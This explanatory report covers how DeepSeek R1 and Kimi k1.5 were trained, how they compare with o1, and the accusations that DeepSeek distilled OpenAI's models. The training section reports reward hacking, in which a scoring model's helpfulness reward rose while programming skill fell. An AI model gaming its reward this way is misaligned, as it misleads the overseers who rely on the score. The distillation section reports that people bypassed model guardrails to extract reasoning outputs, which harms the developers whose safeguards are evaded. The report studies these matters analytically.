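DeepSeek addressed these faults in four stages. It started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable traces, training it to imitate them. DeepSeek called these traces cold-start data.

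The two versions of the paper differ on where those traces came from. In the preprint, DeepSeek listed several approaches it had explored, including prompting unnamed models for detailed answers with reflection. In the later version, DeepSeek said that R1-Zero wrote the solutions, a filter kept those that were correct and readable, and DeepSeek-V3 tidied them up. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style to serve as examples for the rest, and people checked the results. The preprint's vaguer account left more room for the dispute over whether DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs.

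The annotators also rewrote the traces in the first person singular. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, but DeepSeek thought users would find "I" more engaging. It warned that this style could lead users to trust the model too much, and that its engineers had largely designed the lively manner of R1's reasoning. R1's traces are therefore poor evidence of how a model reasons when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

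The second stage was reinforcement learning on checkable problems, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in each trace that were in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable and left mathematics scores about the same, but made coding slightly worse.

Next, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate new training data. It sampled several answers per question, kept the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added roughly 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks that have no simple check. DeepSeek then started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set.

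The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests. DeepSeek kept checking answers automatically where it could. For other requests, it used two models trained on ranked responses to score helpfulness and harmlessness. These scoring models were easy to exploit. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek limited this exploitation by using the scoring models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 updates.

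The Nature version has scores for each stage. The right-hand column covers the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 17.1% |
| After the cold start | 59.0% | 71.7% | 23.2% |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 78.1% | 33.2% |
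| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 34.4% |

Teaching the model to write readable traces lowered its AIME score by almost 19 points, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of that loss. The final R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond (71.5% to 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% to 88.1%). The later stages made the model much better at programming and far easier to use, but the simpler R1-Zero experiment had already produced most of its mathematical ability.

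### What the training cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same number of chips for about 80 hours. Including the time spent generating examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The preprint had not included a cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about another $6 million.

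The smaller figure covers only running a recipe that DeepSeek had already worked out. It excludes salaries, the trials on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave the company confidence to scale up, and the failed attempts at search and process rewards. For a company that already had a strong base model, the final reasoning runs added only about 5% to that model's cost.

### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot trained its model, which could reason about images as well as text, in a slightly different way. *Kimi k1.5技术报告中文版* (2025), a Chinese edition of Moonshot's technical report, first describes how the company chose questions. Moonshot left out multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions because a model can get credit for them with bad reasoning. It then asked a model to guess the answer to each remaining question without any working, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. DeepSeek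 kept its multiple-choice science questions, which suggests that training can still work when the model gets some answers right by luck.

Unlike R1-Zero, k1.5 was trained on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning started. Moonshot used careful prompting to build a small set of long, verified reasoning traces that showed planning, evaluation of intermediate steps, reflection and exploration of alternatives. Light fine-tuning on this set gave the model some of these habits, which reinforcement learning could then develop.

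Moonshot had considered explicit tree search, with a critic to comment on partial solutions. *Inside Kimi 1.5* explains that the company noticed the thoughts and comments are all text, so one model can write them in a single long trace. A model that has its earlier attempts and comments on their errors in its context can carry out a kind of search by continuing to write, so the tree is unnecessary.

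For each question x, Moonshot's algorithm aims to maximise

E[r] − τ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_old),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, π_θ is the model in training, and π_old is the model at the start of the current round. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and τ sets the price of moving away. The problem has a known exact solution:

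new probability of an answer = old probability · exp(r/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If τ were 1, a correct answer would become e, or about 2.72, times more likely relative to a wrong one. Moonshot can't calculate Z exactly, since that would mean adding up every possible answer. It samples k answers, uses their average reward r̄ in place of the term involving Z, and moves the model in the direction

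(1/k) · Σⱼ [ (rⱼ − r̄) · ∇log π_θ(oⱼ | x) − (τ/2) · ∇( log( π_θ(oⱼ | x) / π_old(oⱼ | x) ) )² ].

Here oⱼ is the j-th answer with its trace, and ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. The first part makes better-than-average answers more likely, and the second pulls the model back towards its previous version. For the same four answers as before, the correct one gets a weight of +0.75 and the others −0.25. GRPO would divide both weights by 0.433, so the two teams arrived at nearly the same update from different derivations.

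Moonshot also left out the critic. It reasoned that a critic would score a mistaken step below a correct one, even if the model later noticed and repaired the mistake. Moonshot wanted the model to practise recovering from errors, so it preferred to reward the whole trace if the final answer was right. This is almost the reverse of the argument for process rewards, which is that wrong steps should be discouraged as early as possible.

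Moonshot let k1.5 write up to 128,000 tokens during training and found that accuracy kept improving as it raised the limit. But a few very long answers could hold up a whole batch, so the company stopped each answer after a fixed number of tokens, saved the unfinished ones and continued them in the next round. It called this technique partial rollouts.

It also had to keep the model from writing more than was useful. For each group of answers to a question, Moonshot calculated

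λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct answer received λ as an additional reward. A wrong answer received λ only when λ was negative. For example, if four answers are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens long, their λ values are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. The 2,000-token answer gains half a point if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong, while a correct 10,000-token answer loses half a point. Because the penalty slowed learning at first, Moonshot introduced it only after an initial period of training.

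According to morluto, Moonshot made the long-reasoning model more concise in a separate stage by applying a stronger length penalty and a lower maximum length. The short version scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 using about 3,300 tokens on average, compared with 77.5% for the full model and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

### How close they came to o1

DeepSeek and Moonshot compared their models with different o1 scores. DeepSeek used the version of o1 that OpenAI released to developers on 17 December and took its scores from OpenAI's reports, because the model was hard to access from mainland China. Moonshot used the AIME score that OpenAI had published for o1 in September.

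| Test | R1 | o1, as given by DeepSeek | Kimi k1.5 | o1, as given by Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| MATH, 500 problems | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces, percentile | 96.3 | 96.6 | 94 | 94 |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9% | 63.4% | 62.5% | 67.2% |

k1.5's lead of 3.1 points on AIME amounts to less than half a problem on a 15-problem paper, and its score is below that of the December o1. The LiveCodeBench figures are comparable only within each pair, since the companies tested on different sets of problems.

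Old contest problems may also have been in the training data. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with its tests but acknowledged that this would miss paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better test in that respect because it took place after R1's release. R1 scored 75% on it and o1 80%. The gap could be much wider outside mathematics and programming. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 47.0%. "Comparable" is a fair description of R1's reasoning, the ability that OpenAI had advertised in September, but not of its general knowledge.

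### What the recipes share

Both companies began with a capable base model and a large set of questions whose answers a machine could check. They sampled several long reasoning traces per question, rewarded each based on its outcome, compared that reward with the group's average, and limited how far each update could move the model. The differences seem less important. Moonshot started k1.5 on examples, a step DeepSeek skipped for R1-Zero. Moonshot also controlled the length of the traces directly, while DeepSeek at first let it grow.

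In *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, the education company DeepLearning.AI compared the two recipes and credited o1 with pioneering the approach. The similarity of the two recipes suggests that a well-equipped team could find a working recipe without seeing OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence that each company found its recipe without help, because both had read the same announcement, research papers and eight traces.

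### What the builders took from o1

The most detailed first-hand account comes from Flood Sung, a Moonshot researcher who worked on k1.5 and published an essay about it on the Chinese site Zhihu in January 2025. According to Sung, a colleague had shown more than a year before o1 that long chains of thought worked, by training a very small model on written-out arithmetic until it could calculate with numbers dozens of digits long. Instead of following this up, Moonshot concentrated on letting its models read long documents, because long outputs were slower and much more expensive than long inputs.

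Sung wrote that o1 made him rethink that choice. He reasoned that costs would fall with time, so performance should have come first, and Moonshot needed to build something like o1. He then studied OpenAI's published examples and talks by its researchers, including Noam Brown, and concluded that the model should be free to search in its own text, mistakes included. Imposing a structure such as a search tree, he thought, would only limit it. He also decided that training needed exact rewards from checkable answers. When Moonshot ran the training, the traces grew longer on their own, as DeepSeek had also found.

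This is one participant's recollection, written after the project succeeded, and it may make the work look more straightforward than it was. But Sung had little reason to invent Moonshot's neglect of its own result, which is unflattering to the company. By his account, o1 first changed what Moonshot thought was worth paying for, and then provided clues about method. He drew the right lesson from the same traces that led other groups to build search trees.

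DeepSeek has said less about how o1's announcement affected its work. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint credited OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results at test time by lengthening the chain of thought, and said that earlier work with process rewards, reinforcement learning and search had not matched o1's general reasoning. DeepSeek was clearly trying to match o1, but it did not explain whether the announcement had caused it to start the project, speed it up or change its method.

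In the later version, DeepSeek wrote that it had "conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B (released August 2024) prior to the launch" of o1, which it called the first reasoning model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model made by Alibaba. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version.

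Read literally, the sentence means that DeepSeek was already using the method before 12 September, but "prior to the launch" could also refer to the release of the Alibaba model. DeepSeek said it ran the experiment to make sure the base model had never been trained on a reasoning model's traces, and for that purpose only the base model's age matters. The AIME 2025 scores must come from later testing. Without dated records of the training run, the sentence can't establish that DeepSeek had a head start.

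## Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI's outputs?

Within ten days of R1's release, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have built it partly by distilling OpenAI's models. If R1 learned to reason from OpenAI's outputs, it was not an independent replication, and the four-month lag measures how fast a company can copy a reasoning model rather than rebuild one.

### The accusations

OpenAI at first said only that it was "aware of and reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further on Fox News on 28 January 2025. He claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but did not describe it. OpenAI declined to give Fortune details, Nolan reported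 in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025).

The most specific claim came from anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). They said that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The article does not say which model produced the data. GPT-4o's answers could have helped DeepSeek train an ordinary chat model, such as the DeepSeek-V3 it released that December, but they would not have contained o1's reasoning.

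In April 2025, the US House committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. According to CyberScoop, industry leaders told the committee of evidence that DeepSeek employees used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts for American models. An unnamed OpenAI executive wrote to the committee that the employees had bypassed guardrails to "extract reasoning outputs". Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI also said DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models for grading.

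"Reasoning outputs" could mean o1's hidden traces, the summaries that ChatGPT users saw, or the working that even GPT-4o writes out when a user asks. Only the hidden traces would have given DeepSeek the text that OpenAI was trying to protect.

OpenAI made a broader accusation in a memo to the same committee in February 2026. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways" (quoted in The News). A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) describes this as an effort to train R1's successor. The passages quoted in the two articles give no dates or quantities that would connect the collection of outputs to R1 itself. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, made that connection in a statement, saying that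 Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

Other developers have made similar charges about later models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek. In some of them, the user asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A company could use the same method on a model that hides its reasoning traces, but it would get a reconstruction, not the original traces. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relayed reports that both companies had trained newer models on the outputs of a recent OpenAI model.

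These later cases make it more believable that DeepSeek was willing to collect outputs in 2024, but they can't show that it did so or that the outputs made much difference. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls for sanctions but concedes that outsiders find it hard to measure how much capability a distillation campaign adds. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models but thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason they keep up.

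Users had also noticed that DeepSeek's model sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told the Associated Press that the most likely reason was that DeepSeek had trained it on millions of ChatGPT conversations. But chatbots often make things up, as O'Brien and Chan pointed out in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). The web also contains a lot of text in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT. A model can learn the phrase from that text without anyone at DeepSeek having queried OpenAI's models, and the phrase has nothing to do with solving mathematics problems.

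In the distillation that DeepSeek's papers describe, the company used outputs from its own model, R1, to train smaller open models made by Meta and Alibaba.

### How the outputs could have got in

OpenAI's text could have entered DeepSeek's training by accident or on purpose, and at different stages. The possible exposure differs between R1-Zero and R1, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from the base model.

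| Route | Could it affect R1-Zero? | Could it affect R1? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text in the base model's web data | Yes | Yes |
| The cold-start traces | No | Yes |
| Outputs that DeepSeek collected on purpose | Only if it put them in the base model's data | Yes, during fine-tuning or when training the scoring models |

The AI-written text on the web came mostly from ordinary chat models. It can't have included many raw o1 traces, since OpenAI had published only eight.

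If DeepSeek's later account is right, R1-Zero generated the first versions of the cold-start traces and DeepSeek-V3 cleaned them up, so OpenAI's models did not write them. OpenAI's models could still have influenced the traces indirectly, because V3 may have learned from ChatGPT's text and passed on some of its style.

OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek deliberately collected outputs from OpenAI's models. For R1, DeepSeek could have added collected answers to the 800,000 examples used in the second fine-tuning, or used OpenAI's models to rank responses for the scoring models that judged helpfulness and harmlessness. The alleged grading could not have influenced R1-Zero's rewards in the same way, because a program calculated them. R1-Zero also had no worked solutions to imitate, so any OpenAI text that reached it must have come through DeepSeek-V3-Base.

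### What DeepSeek told the referees

Nature published the revised R1 paper on 17 September 2025, after referees had questioned DeepSeek about its data. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek told them R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The company acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web and so would have taken in any AI-written text already there. In the paper, DeepSeek said that this text could have included outputs from OpenAI's models, but that any inclusion was unintentional.

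The denial is fairly narrow, since it is only about copying "reasoning examples". It covers the part of the accusation that matters most here, that R1 got its reasoning from o1, but it would not cover using GPT-4o to write a polite email for the general fine-tuning data, for instance, or to rank two translations.

The referees could not fully check it, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an essay by a researcher who published a critique of the Nature paper, criticizes the supplement for listing how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not where the data came from or how the company collected it. OpenAI has not published its evidence either, so outsiders have to rely on each company's description of its own private records.

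### Testing a model that could not have seen o1

An experiment can partly avoid this problem by applying reinforcement learning to a base model older than o1. If that model also learns to reason, o1's traces can't be necessary.

DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B is such a test, because Alibaba released that model before any company had put a reasoning model on the market. After the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-trained version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. Its lead over Alibaba's version was about as large on AIME 2025.

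The trained model solved more than twice the share of AIME 2024 problems that GPT-4o did, though GPT-4o was probably far larger. It can't have memorised the AIME 2025 problems from Alibaba's training data, because Alibaba released the model before the contest took place. The comparison with Alibaba's version is not strictly before and after, because Alibaba had given that version a different kind of further training, but the gap is large and o1's traces can't explain it.

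DeepSeek ran this control itself, so outside replications are valuable. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO, the update rule DeepSeek had used, to ten base models from several companies. The team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, TikTok and a Beijing university, trained each model on only about 8,000 school and competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These are the results for five of the models, with AIME scores averaged over 32 runs.

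| Base model | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 19.4% | 39.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.6% | 70.6% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.6% | 80.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.6% | 82.4% | 4.5% | 27.2% |

DeepSeek-Math-7B is the most useful of these models for this question because it dates from February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. During training, its answers grew from around 300 tokens to more than 1,200, and it became three to four times as likely to check its work or go through possibilities one by one. Zeng, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label these habits in the answers, but not to train the models. Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024, developed the same habits. So a model can start to check its own work under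 this kind of training without being trained on o1 traces.

Neither of those two models made progress on AIME, though. The Qwen2.5 models did much better, but Zeng, Huang and colleagues found that they already checked and corrected themselves before any reinforcement learning. The team attributed this to the large amount of synthetic data (text written by AI models) in the models' original training. A short run on a small set of problems is a weak test of what the other models could eventually have done. Still, the results suggest that what a base model has already learned matters a great deal.

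Qwen2-Math-7B can't have been trained on text from o1, but it may well have been trained on text from GPT-4, through web pages or synthetic data. This is the main limit of DeepSeek's control experiment, which therefore can't show that reinforcement learning would have worked as well on a model trained on no AI-written text. Such a model would have been hard to find by 2024.

The other limit is the control's smaller scale, and its AIME score was far below R1-Zero's. DeepSeek showed that the method works without o1's traces, but it did not repeat the full-size experiment on a base model whose training data outsiders could inspect.

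### How good was the base model already?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, thinks the base model deserves more of the credit. He explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the model learns nothing from a problem if all its guesses are wrong, so it must already guess fairly well. In his account, training takes a correct answer that was already among the model's likely guesses and makes it the most likely one.

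How much a model can learn from its own attempts depends heavily on how accurate it is at the start. R1-Zero began at 15.6% on AIME. If every problem were equally hard for it, it would solve about 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts. A model with 0.6% accuracy, which is what DeepSeek-Math-7B had even after training, would solve only about 9% at least once. Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers both figures, but the weaker model would still have far fewer successes to learn from.

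If Kambhampati is right that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model more likely to give answers it could already produce, OpenAI's text could have made an important contribution by improving the answers DeepSeek-V3-Base produced before that training. But there is some evidence that reinforcement learning does more. Zeng, Huang and colleagues gave the original and trained versions of Mistral-Small-24B up to 128 attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. The trained version stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead. If training had only made existing answers more likely, the original should have nearly caught up with enough attempts. However, this result comes from a single model that is much smaller than DeepSeek's.

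Imitation of GPT-4o also does not easily explain the strength of DeepSeek-V3-Base. Science News notes that the base model was already more accurate than GPT-4o on the reasoning problems. GPT-4o's text could still have helped, particularly if DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions, but the base model must have learned much of its mathematics elsewhere.

R1-Zero's first traces were short and almost never contained the word "wait", which is common in o1's cipher trace. A base model that had absorbed many o1-style traces would probably have written more like o1 from the beginning. This evidence is only suggestive, because reinforcement learning can amplify a habit that is very rare at first, and Zeng, Huang and colleagues found that counts of such words correlate weakly with actual checking.

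### What the experts concluded

Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X the same week OpenAI made its accusation. He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Chen had no commercial reason to flatter a rival and, unlike any outside expert, he knew how OpenAI had trained o1. His remark is therefore the best available evidence that the two methods were similar.

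It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's training data. Chen was judging a research paper, and a company can work out a method itself while also training on a competitor's answers. "Independently" also can't mean without hints, since OpenAI had announced in September that it used reinforcement learning.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is a fair standard for a scientific paper, but companies rarely publish enough about their training data for readers to rule out an undisclosed source.

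Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, another of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be certain R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples. He put more weight on other laboratories' replications, which suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough not to need those examples. This is the strongest argument in DeepSeek's favour because it doesn't depend on trusting the company. However, DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's outputs even if it didn't need them.

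### R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero very likely counts as an independent replication of o1. It learned to reason at length mainly through its own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and o1's traces were probably not involved. DeepSeek gave it no solutions to imitate, its early traces did not look like o1's, and similar training produced similar habits in models older than o1. Ordinary ChatGPT text in the base model's training data probably helped somewhat, as it would have helped almost any model trained on the web by then.

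R1 is harder to judge, because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of examples that outsiders can't inspect. If DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, they probably explain little of R1's mathematical ability, since it scored barely higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024. They could have contributed more to its readable style, general helpfulness or programming, where the later training stages doubled its score on hard problems. But DeepSeek's own data and further reinforcement learning could also explain those gains, and neither company has published the records that would settle the question.

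## Would rivals have built reasoning models without o1's example?

DeepSeek probably rebuilt o1's method without copying o1's reasoning traces, but it published its results after OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning worked. Rivals would very likely have built reasoning models without that announcement, because researchers had published most of the parts of the method by the summer of 2024. Estimates of how much longer they would have taken range from one month to two years.

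### What researchers had already published

The oldest close relative of o1's method is STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner", from March 2022. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a guess-and-check loop, fine-tuning a language model on its own successful reasoning and repeating the process with the improved model. They described this as an approximation to reinforcement learning with the objective

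J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ],

which has the gradient

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ].

Here xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its known answer. The model writes the reasoning r̂ᵢ and the answer ŷᵢ, and p is the probability it gives them. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective therefore rewards the model for reaching the known answer without scoring its reasoning, as R1-Zero's accuracy reward did almost three years later.

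But STaR explored much less than R1-Zero. It took only the model's most likely attempt at each question, and the zero in the formula meant that the model learned nothing from failures. To use the failed questions, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer, asked it for reasoning that would lead to it, and trained the model on that reasoning as if it had never seen the hint.

They tested the method on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger (73.0%). On sums of up to five digits it scored 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to answer without reasoning. These tasks take only a few lines of working, so nobody could tell from the results what might happen if a model could write for thousands of tokens.

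OpenAI's own best-known contribution was *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which used a process reward model to choose among finished solutions to mathematics problems. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits it with first showing that such step-by-step verification improves mathematical reasoning, although *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also cites a 2022 paper for process supervision. *Program Learning* also points out that a process reward model is itself trained, so it can be gamed in ways that a programmed check of the answer can't. As a guide to o1, the OpenAI paper may have hurt rivals more than it helped them, because it pointed towards the step scores that DeepSeek later tried and dropped.

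DeepSeek came closest. In February 2024, Shao and colleagues already had about 144,000 training questions and GRPO, the update rule DeepSeek later used for R1. But they scored answers with a trained reward model instead of checking them for correctness, and they limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's initial limit was 32 times higher. A model limited to 1,024 tokens can't learn to use 10,000 on problems where that would help. Training raised the MATH score by 4.9 percentage points, which was useful but gave DeepSeek little reason to expect anything like o1.

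In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a second system for geometry had together reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof combined a language model with the reinforcement learning of AlphaZero and wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. This showed, two months before o1, that reinforcement learning could produce strong mathematical reasoning. But AlphaProof relied on search and formal proofs and took up to three days on some problems, so it was not an obvious template for a chatbot that reasons in English.

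Rivals were also very interested in the general idea. In its introduction to an interview with the o1 team, Sequoia Capital called the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning "a holy grail for many leading AI labs".

### Why nobody had put the parts together

The simplest explanation is that the models weren't good enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert surveys the earlier work and writes that several sources suggest this kind of training became viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Some rough arithmetic shows why there might be a threshold. If steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes a 20-step solution about 12% of the time, while a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. Weak models rarely produce a long correct solution for the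 training to reinforce.

For much of the 30 months between STaR and o1, a rival that tried o1's method would probably have failed, so the delay looks less like an oversight. Independent discovery was only just becoming feasible when OpenAI announced o1.

A second reason, according to Lambert, is that the earlier methods either did not scale as far as R1's or improved mathematics and coding but made models worse at everything else. A company with a popular chatbot would hesitate to spend heavily on a method that made the chatbot worse at ordinary requests.

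### The rumours about Q* and Strawberry

Rivals had also heard about OpenAI's work on reasoning before o1 came out. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal project called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and cited a source who compared it to STaR, a published method whose training loop rivals could look up.

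No rival released a comparable model in the nearly ten months between the first report and o1-preview. DeepSeek then released R1-Lite-Preview 69 days after o1-preview. This suggests that seeing the results mattered much more than hearing rumours about them. But base models were also improving, so rivals would have found the method easier to build in autumn 2024 than a year earlier, whatever OpenAI did.

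### Did Tülu 3 start before o1?

Tülu 3, the open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful test because its developers published a reward method very similar to o1's without setting out to copy o1. Ai2 released the model on 21 November 2024, 70 days after o1-preview. In the launch post, *Tülu 3*, Lambert wrote that the team's target had been Llama 3.1, which Meta had released in July. He compared the new training method, which he called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to two academic methods, VinePPO and Quiet-STaR, and promised to write later about how it related to o1.

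In Latent Space's podcast interview *The RLVR Revolution* (2025), Lambert said his team got the idea from a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later moved to Anthropic. Lambert had been trying to arrange his own interview with Schulman, who confirmed several of his guesses about how companies train their models and added, as Lambert remembered it, that "everyone just does RL on outputs".

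He did not date the conversation. The Llama target suggests that Tülu 3 as a project owed little to o1, but Ai2 could have added the reinforcement learning stage after September. The idea was also not independent of the large companies, since it came from a remark by someone who had worked at one. If Schulman's "everyone" was accurate, several companies were already rewarding correct answers in some form but had not decided to do it on a much larger scale and let the answers grow longer.

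Tülu 3 would have given rivals some encouragement to build reasoning models. At launch, Ai2 used the method as a final training step, and only for mathematics and following precise instructions. On 30 January 2025, Ai2 (2025) reported applying the same recipe to a 405-billion-parameter model and seeing a larger gain on MATH than with its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Even without o1, a company reading Ai2's work in early 2025 would have had code, data and a hint that larger models benefited more.

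### The dispute over OpenAI's openness

In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it "crazy" that the company had described the principles behind o1. Replies differed widely on how much the disclosure had mattered. One view was that the field would have converged on the method within one to two years, while another was that silence would have delayed rivals by about one more month.

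These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they can refer to different scenarios. If OpenAI had released o1 without mentioning reinforcement learning, rivals would still have had the test scores, the long delays, the token counts and the press reports about STaR, so a strong team might plausibly have needed only one extra month. If OpenAI had kept the model secret, rivals would have had far less reason to look for the method, and an extra year or more is easier to believe.

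Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, relayed a claim that supports the second picture. A source he considered credible had told him that OpenAI's staff believed other leading companies had already worked out something similar to o1, when in fact those companies were well behind. According to the source, OpenAI had also held back the improvements for some time, so the release helped its rivals more than the company expected. Greenblatt concluded that secrecy about reasoning models had worked surprisingly well despite all the press coverage.

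Someone in the discussion asked what other companies could have learned from the release that they had not already learned from the rumours. Someone replied that the few details that leaked had helped a lot, mostly because people could use the model and less because of OpenAI's post. The reply added that rivals had not been very motivated to copy the work before the release because they weren't sure how important it was or how good the results were.

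The claim that o1 motivated rivals has good support. Moonshot acted on its own results with long chains of thought only after seeing o1, according to Flood Sung. There is less evidence that rivals learned mostly by using the model. Sung said he studied OpenAI's published examples and its researchers' talks, and users could not see o1's raw traces. Using o1 would have shown a rival that the gains held up on the rival's own problems, which would have helped it decide whether to spend money on a similar model, but it would have revealed less about how to train one.

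Greenblatt's main claim relies on one anonymous source and is hard to reconcile with Schulman's remark. Both could be true if other companies were using reinforcement learning on checkable answers but had not yet seen the results of training a strong model this way for a long time.

### How long other companies took

The companies with the most researchers and computing power were not the first to catch up with OpenAI, which suggests that its announcement did not contain everything a rival needed.

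| Company | First public reasoning model | Release | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3, in its reasoning mode | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

DeepSeek's preview came before all four. Google had built AlphaGo and AlphaProof, so it had as much experience with reinforcement learning as any company, yet it took more than three months to release an experimental model. Anthropic took five and a half months. Everyone received the same information on the same day, so the differences must come from something else, such as the quality of each company's base model, its computing budget, or how quickly its managers changed priorities.

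The delays also count against the view that everyone was about to release a reasoning model anyway. A company that was a month from finishing its own in September would probably have announced it before the following February. But a company may have had the method working well before it released a model. OpenAI had held o1 back, and Anthropic may have spent some of its five months on safety tests or combining reasoning with ordinary chat in one model.

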